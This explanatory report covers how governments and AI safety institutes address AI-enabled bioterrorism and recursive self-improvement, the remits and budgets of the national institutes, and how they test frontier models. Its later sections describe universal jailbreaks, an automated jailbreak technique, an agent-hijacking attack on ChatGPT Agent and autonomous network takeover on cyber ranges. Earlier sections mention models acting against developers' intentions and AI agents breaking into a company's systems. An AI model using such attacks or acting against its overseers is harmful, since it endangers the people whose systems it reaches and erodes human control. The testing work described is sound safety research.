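# How governments and AI safety institutes try to prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism and runaway self-improvement

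## Two dangers and why governments are asked to act

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to learn what the most capable systems can do and to keep them from causing large-scale harm. In its present form, this oversight dates from 2023 and includes testing institutes, safety laws, controls on laboratory materials and some agreements between states. Two extreme dangers drive much of the debate about how far it should go. One is that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. The other is that AI systems take over the research that produces new AI systems and improve faster than people can check them.

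The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude. A developer produces one in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model they define performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A US reporting duty of 2023 began at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would keep ten thousand chips busy for almost four months if each did a thousand trillion operations a second without a pause.

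### A group that wants a pathogen

To start an epidemic, a small group with limited expertise must choose an agent, obtain it or the DNA to make it, grow it and release it, and it can fail at any of these steps. Even the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had funds and trained scientists in the early 1990s, killed nobody in its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin; the deaths for which it is known came from nerve gas. The fear about AI is that a frontier model could supply the expertise a small group lacks by explaining methods, answering follow-up questions and finding the mistake when an experiment goes wrong.

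Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with other available resources such as the internet. A model that only repeats textbook information therefore gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed conversations with ChatGPT and judged some of the answers accurate and simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Both findings are good evidence that the refusals companies train into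 their models can fail. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because an expert who grades a text does not learn whether its reader could carry out the work in a laboratory or could have found the same text in a library.

This danger is misuse, in which a person outside the company uses a working product to cause harm. There are two obvious places to intervene. A company can control access to the model by vetting customers, watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. Suppliers and public authorities can control the materials, above all made-to-order DNA, without which much of the model's advice is useless.

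Controlling access does not work for open-weight models, however, because the developer has published the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Such models trail the best closed ones by a few months. On cyber tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap may differ for biological skill. But if it is at all similar, a safeguard on a closed model delays access to dangerous capabilities only by months, and after that prevention depends on the controls on materials.

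### A company whose models build their successors

The second case is a real one, in which Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, uses Claude to build the next Claude. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September the figure was above 90% of code contributions, according to a stock-market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates safety audits. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

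Anthropic concedes that the volume of code overstates the gain in productivity, but an outside estimate also suggests that AI is speeding up the company's progress. METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI models can do, studied Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's finding that human researchers remain in control of the process.

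This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In its full form, no human takes part. Anthropic says that its models cannot do this yet, and that they are still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. But it does not think it is safe to rely on that gap, because most progress in AI, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, which is the kind of work its models already do well.

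The harm could come about in two ways. First, today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic writes that such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Second, the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened, because its measurements of its own pace are delayed. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports this warning from the same filing.

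The danger of runaway self-improvement arises during ordinary AI development, without anyone intending harm. Vetting customers, screening DNA, or imposing rules that take effect only when a model goes on sale would do nothing about it. The acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased models that Anthropic was using inside the company, a practice policy writers call internal deployment. Addressing this danger requires acting on training runs and on what developers do with models before the public hears of them.

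The two dangers overlap in one case, the theft of an unreleased model's weights. The thief gets the model's abilities without any of the safeguards that a company puts around a public product, so a lapse in internal security can lead to misuse.

### The case for a public role

Companies already test their models and publish safety policies, so it is fair to ask what a government adds.

The plainest reason for governments to act is that an epidemic or an AI system out of control would mainly harm people who never bought the product and had no say in its release. Courts can make a company pay only after the damage is done, and the damage from an epidemic could exceed everything the company owns. Societies faced this problem long ago with aircraft, a precedent that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws on in a June 2026 essay. He argues that frontier models should have to pass technical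 tests and audits, and that the state should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

Governments are also asked to act because judging whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous may require classified knowledge about past weapons programmes or what particular groups are attempting. Company testers mostly lack that knowledge, and officials cannot simply share it with them. Governments can also lack information that companies hold. In the cases that Herald Business relays, OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not tell law enforcement, and no US law required it to.

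Governments are also asked to act because only a state can impose the same rules on everyone within its borders, including the unwilling. A company can bind itself but not its rivals, and in this industry a rival that ignores a promise gains by it. Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the race and achieve little else. Amodei has welcomed the voluntary commitments that US companies have made, but according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argues that a single company's retreat from them would be enough to endanger the public.

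Finally, a developer that judges its own safety has a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, told investors in its filing that using Claude to build Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening the company's lead. It also acknowledged that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk. Anthropic has to weigh that risk against the benefits of faster development, and it raised $81.3 billion from the public on 19 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

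Inviting an outside reviewer only partly helps. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it sensitive data and then redacted much of the resulting report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details would show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it is also an argument for a public body that could read the unredacted text under a duty of secrecy, since otherwise the company decides both what to measure and who may see the measurements.

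### The case for restraint

Governments might still do the job badly. The people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. The state-backed AI Security Institute lists over 100 technical staff. InfoCom reports that Anthropic alone has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (the work of making models act as intended), security and related tasks, and plans to move more than 100 others. A regulator so outnumbered may take the industry's word, or write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a start-up that makes AI video tools, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would hold power over it.

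That complaint is fair, and recent American practice supports it somewhat. In 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Officials can evidently act forcefully and quickly without a settled law. The two camps disagree about whether that is a reason to deny them further powers or to write those powers into law, with conditions and a right of appeal.

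Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. Anthropic reports that the length of task which models can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if a bill took two years from draft to force, models would by then handle tasks 64 times as long as when it was drafted. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, treats this mismatch between the pace of lawmaking and that of AI as a reason to start at once. One can as easily conclude that a detailed statute will be obsolete by the time it takes effect, and that legislators should confine themselves to duties (to test, to report, to allow inspection) that do not depend on this year's technology.

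The strongest objection in Washington is that a country that slows down may be overtaken. President Trump has cited China's chance to catch up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, according to Freedom Bunker, and his proposed law would not bind Chinese laboratories. He would protect the lead by cutting off China's supply of chips and its remote access to data centres. Anthropic acknowledges that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

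This objection applies more strongly to measures against runaway self-improvement than to measures against bioterrorism. Checking orders for synthetic DNA doesn't slow a country down in the AI race, and testing a finished model for biological knowledge slows it only a little. Limits on training, or on the use of new models in research, slow it directly, which helps explain why the proposals about self-improvement are more contested.

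### From Bletchley to the autumn of 2026

Governments first took up these dangers together in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration naming biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models at about the same time. Days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes Amodei calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate struck out the provision in July.

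Pressure for rules returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the end of the month Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Some members of Congress wanted far more. Representative Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require tests and a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. He still rejected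 a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar renewed his call to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. By early December Congress had not enacted Amodei's proposal or Casar's.

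## The national institutes that test advanced AI

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Nine other governments, counting the European Union as one, have since created or backed a counterpart. Only the EU's AI Office can order a company to hand over information, with fines for refusing, while the others see only what developers agree to show them.

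| Body | Began | Parent body | Form | Power over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | November 2023 | Science ministry; from 2026 the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | New institute | None | Tests of frontier models, research on safeguards |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | New centre | None | Tests of US and foreign models, voluntary standards |
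| AI Office (EU) | Early 2024 | European Commission | Regulator | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | New unit in an existing agency | None | Guidance on testing |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Existing research centre with a new task | None | Testing methods |
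| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | New unit in a state laboratory | None | Research on risks and testing |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry | New institute working through existing research bodies | None | Funding and directing safety research |
| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Network of existing bodies | None | Coordinating evaluation work |
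| India | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Network of universities and institutes | None | Research projects on safe AI |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | New institute | None | Testing, advice to regulators |
| CnAISDA (China) | February 2025 | No single parent | Association of universities, laboratories and state research bodies | None | Research exchange, contact with foreign institutes |

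Several of these are institutes in name only. Singapore gave the title to a university's Digital Trust Centre, which had been running since 2022. France's INESIA links the state cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, the national testing laboratory and a government data unit, which all keep their own heads and budgets. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact, but ministries and the internet regulator still hold power over Chinese developers. Such arrangements cost little and are quick to start. Even the bodies that governments built from scratch are mostly small. Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, and Australia promised A$29.9 million for its own.

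### Dropping the word "safety"

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute changed first, becoming the AI Security Institute in February. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, argued in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

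All of Kyle's examples are forms of misuse, but the institute stayed interested in AI that escapes its makers' control. By November 2026 its directors were warning the prime minister about recursive self-improvement. The change narrowed the institute's remit in the areas least related to bioterrorism and runaway self-improvement.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to serve as industry's contact point in government, develop voluntary standards, assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that Lutnick considered burdensome. Its daily work seems to have changed less than its stated purpose. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two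 people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models much as it had under President Biden.

The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, when US agencies had to start calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". It tests the same systems as before.

### The British institute

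The AI Security Institute hires from the companies it examines and from the intelligence services. Its staff pages from mid-2026 list a chief scientist and a research director who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

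The British institute has a large budget for a body of its kind. The American institute, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The two ratios agree if Transformer counted a loan that raises CAISSI's money to about $15 million this year. Together, they imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

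The government promised the institute another £120 million ahead of the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' spending at the present rate, but how much it adds each year depends on how long it has to last. The technology industry welcomed the increase, which its trade association had asked for, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

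Companies have practical reasons to cooperate with Britain's AI Security Institute, even though it cannot compel them. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible, said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models. A developer that learns of a vulnerability before releasing a model can fix it. Companies also publish some of these findings in system cards, which accompany a model and describe its tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, its strongest models of the summer, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from its American counterpart. The institute also publishes its own reports, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together results from two years of tests.

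But a company can stop cooperating at any time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first letting the UK institute test it, though it had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The company gave no public reason. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers, although OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

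The problem had spread by the end of the month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep their next models from the institute, after the White House reportedly asked them to let American testers go first. If this report is right, the institute's good relations with the developers were not enough to secure access, because the American government has far more leverage over them than Britain does. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it has not done so, and a company could respond to such a law by launching elsewhere first.

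Inside the British government, by contrast, the institute has a good deal of influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Computer Weekly reported that a minister announced in July 2026 that the institute would move from the science ministry to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed the science ministry as its parent.

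On 30 November, the institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), and Burnham read part of the letter's conclusion to a committee of MPs the same day. The directors told him that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though they expressed much uncertainty. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, and offered its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

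Members of Parliament have found the institute harder to reach. A committee investigating AI, business and the future of work asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date during the recess, when members would be away. In a letter that UK Parliament published, the committee's chair complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The episode is minor, but it shows how a body without a founding statute can avoid scrutiny. The prime minister decides whether the institute has access to him and, to a large extent, whether it is accountable to anyone else.

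### CAISSI

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, raises this to about $15 million. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

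The US institute has talented staff but too few of them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, leads its work on AI safety, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that such people are hard to recruit when private companies pay them much more. He wanted to bring them in for limited periods and agreed that this would take money.

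CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in November.

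The White House also restricted what the centre could publish in the same period. In May it had the centre take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the dispute behind these restrictions. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in judging models. Other officials resented that a new group had arrived to do work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role, while David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that heavy testing by anyone would slow the industry.

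Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed public assessment of which model gives the best help with a pathogen would be useful to someone planning an attack. The British institute faces the same risk but still publishes, reporting trends across many models. The June instruction was supposed to cover a transition period, but five months later the centre's assessments had not reappeared. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the centre's parent, did launch a separate platform in July to grade models' performance in selected areas.

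Tests are useful only if somebody acts on the results, and the record on that is poor. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which cut off foreign users. The centre appears to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders decided the outcome, and the centre's tests had little effect on it. No law requires the government or the companies to take the centre's findings into account.

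### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would date the invitation to April, the month Burns was removed. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP), citing two anonymous former officials, reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's questions about the centre.

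Critics see a loss of independence. A technical agency is supposed to publish what it measures, whether or not the result is convenient. Staff who report to a political office may be pressed to soften findings about companies it favours or toughen findings about companies it dislikes, and if the findings stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

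Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. The events of June offer some support for this view. The centre had apparently run its tests in time for the decision on Mythos and Fable, yet the results seem to have had little influence on the people who made it.

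The centre had little independence to lose, though both sides assume otherwise. It was already inside the Commerce Department, nominally at arm's length from the president, when the White House dismissed its director and stopped its reports from being published. Closeness to a head of government also need not be harmful, since Britain moved its own institute to the centre of government in the same year and continued to publish its findings. The critics have the stronger argument until the American centre gets a bigger budget and a permanent director and starts publishing again, which would support the optimistic reading. None of this had happened by the time of the Associated Press report.

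In June the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre's present duties into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it. House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some members have talked of moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience in national security work, because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote growth, which could conflict with safety.

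A statute would make the centre harder to dismantle and help it recruit staff, but would not by itself make anyone act on its results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing is unclear if the largest companies are also being encouraged to build their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it has hired but not a government one, although companies can currently refuse to let CAISI test their models.

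### The International Network

Nine of these governments and Kenya compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members. Governments can join without an institute. Kenya takes part through a government office, and Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute.

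The members adopted the current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. The US administration, which had removed "safety" from its own centre's name, could also continue to work with the other members on measurement.

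The main product so far is a series of joint tests, in which several governments examine the same model and compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the first, which ran in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public question sets covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. They used two different testing platforms and recorded every choice they made, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. This let them see how much of the difference between their scores came from those choices rather than from the model. Without such comparisons, two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and be unable to find out why.

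The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025 (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States among the participants. In the full study, the teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of having another AI model mark the answers, which is a common shortcut.

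A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. A regulator was therefore learning the same techniques as several bodies without regulatory powers. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how well the agents did.

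None of the three exercises covered biological weapons or automated AI research, probably in part because tests of dangerous biological knowledge contain material that governments hesitate to share with a group of ten. The shared methods are least developed for the two dangers that most worry the institutes' funders.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and in July they issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It offers guidance drawn from the members' work and treats third-party evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption of advanced AI". The Network's audience now includes private testing firms and businesses that buy AI, as well as governments.

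That guidance is voluntary. The Network is not based on a treaty, and it cannot require members to test models or to publish or share their results. It also cannot obtain models for them. Britain was the Network's coordinator in September 2026, but that role did not entitle its AI Security Institute to access Mythos 5.1.

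## How a government tests a frontier model

Government testers run two kinds of tests on a frontier model. A capability test measures what the model can do without safeguards. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the finished product, with its refusal training and filters in place. Officials need both results because weak safeguards matter much more when the model is capable of giving dangerous help. For an open-weight model, the capability test matters most because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

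Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had examined more than 30 models by December 2025. No institute can test every model, so AISI concentrates on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024).

### What the developer provides

Because Britain relies on voluntary agreements, AISI first has to agree with the developer on which version of the model it may use, for how long, and with which protections switched on. These terms limit what AISI can conclude.

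At a minimum, testers can use the public product as any customer would, which shows them what an ordinary user can obtain today. But when the model refuses a question about a toxin, they cannot tell whether it could have answered, so they learn little about its capability.

To find out what a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards. Some safeguards come from the model's training, so the developer has to supply a differently trained copy. Others are classifiers, separate programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests, which the developer can turn off. Tests on such a version approximate what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards, but they overstate what most people could do with the product on sale.

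Testers may also ask how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards. The training details help them check whether the model saw their questions during training, in which case a high score may reflect memory. Knowing what the filters are meant to detect helps them choose where to attack. AISI reported in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

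Testers with poor access to a model may miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses their requests, or exaggerate a danger because they do not know about a safeguard that would stop it.

### Building a test

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. An institute can publicly describe such tests with less risk than work on pathogens.

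Testers begin with a threat scenario, which is a statement of who might do what harm and with what help. In one scenario, an attacker who already has access to a company's computer network directs an AI agent to take over the network. The scenario determines what kind of test is needed. Testers should examine the model's answers if the worry is an amateur seeking advice, but they have to let the model act if the worry is an agent working alone.

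They then break the attack into steps. AISI built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones", and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, real attacks require people to chain dozens of steps together across many machines, which can take experts days or weeks.

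Testers need a task to represent each step of an attack. The range includes all 32 steps in sequence, but AISI also uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each exercise isolates a single skill, which helps testers see where a model falls short but gives little evidence of whether it can use those skills in sequence. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025, but failed most of its attempts on the range. No institute can rehearse a whole biological attack, so testers in biology have to rely more on substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks.

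Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model can fail because its instructions were clumsy, it lacked a tool or it ran out of time. Testers therefore rewrite the instructions, add software that lets the model run programs, and give it a large budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the range, and performance was still improving at that limit.

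A comparison with people gives the score a meaning. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range. This is an estimate and not a timing, which is a common weakness of such comparisons. In a larger set of self-contained cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the others, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

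### What ten attempts showed

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since the three successful attempts completed every step, the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack machinery.

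In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the earlier version. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would by chance differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had completed that range before.

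Judging a model by its score requires a threshold, a level of ability at which extra precautions apply. Developers set most of these thresholds in their own safety policies. AISI does not pass or fail models, and it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not wish to impose requirements on developers. In this case, it reported that Mythos Preview could, at a minimum, attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

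Finally, the institute shares its findings with the developer, national security agencies and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and publishes some of them. When AISI published its Mythos Preview results, it also advised businesses to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep logs.

The result leaves the risk of real harm uncertain. The simulated network had no defenders and none of the usual tools for detecting intruders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. A real security team might have stopped it at step five. AISI acknowledged that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But a criminal with a larger budget might get more out of the model than the testers did. AISI also did not measure uplift,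 because it compared the model with a human expert and did not test people using the model.

### Testing the safeguards

In a safeguard test, institute staff called red-teamers play the attacker. They look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safety rules on almost any question, and usually measure how long it takes to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's science ministry, DSIT. The institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

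Several hours of expert work would deter many amateurs, but software can replace some of that work. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire something similar, the hours a human expert needs to break a safeguard will be a poor measure of the protection it gives.

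Developers increasingly rely on several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes layers in a model's training, deployment and later monitoring. Testers therefore have to attack the whole product, because flaws that look harmless individually can be dangerous together.

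In 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two security flaws that they at first thought useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time, and under certain conditions it would have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI described the episode in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) as an example of how such testing leads to repairs.

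A developer can often close a loophole of this kind within days, but it cannot easily remove a dangerous skill from a finished model. If a capability test reveals such a skill, the developer faces harder choices, such as restricting who may use the model or delaying its release.

### Where tests mislead

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a successful test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed test doesn't establish an upper bound. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at an attack on each try, ten tries will all fail about 60% of the time, but an attacker who tries a hundred times will almost certainly succeed at least once. A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too small a budget.

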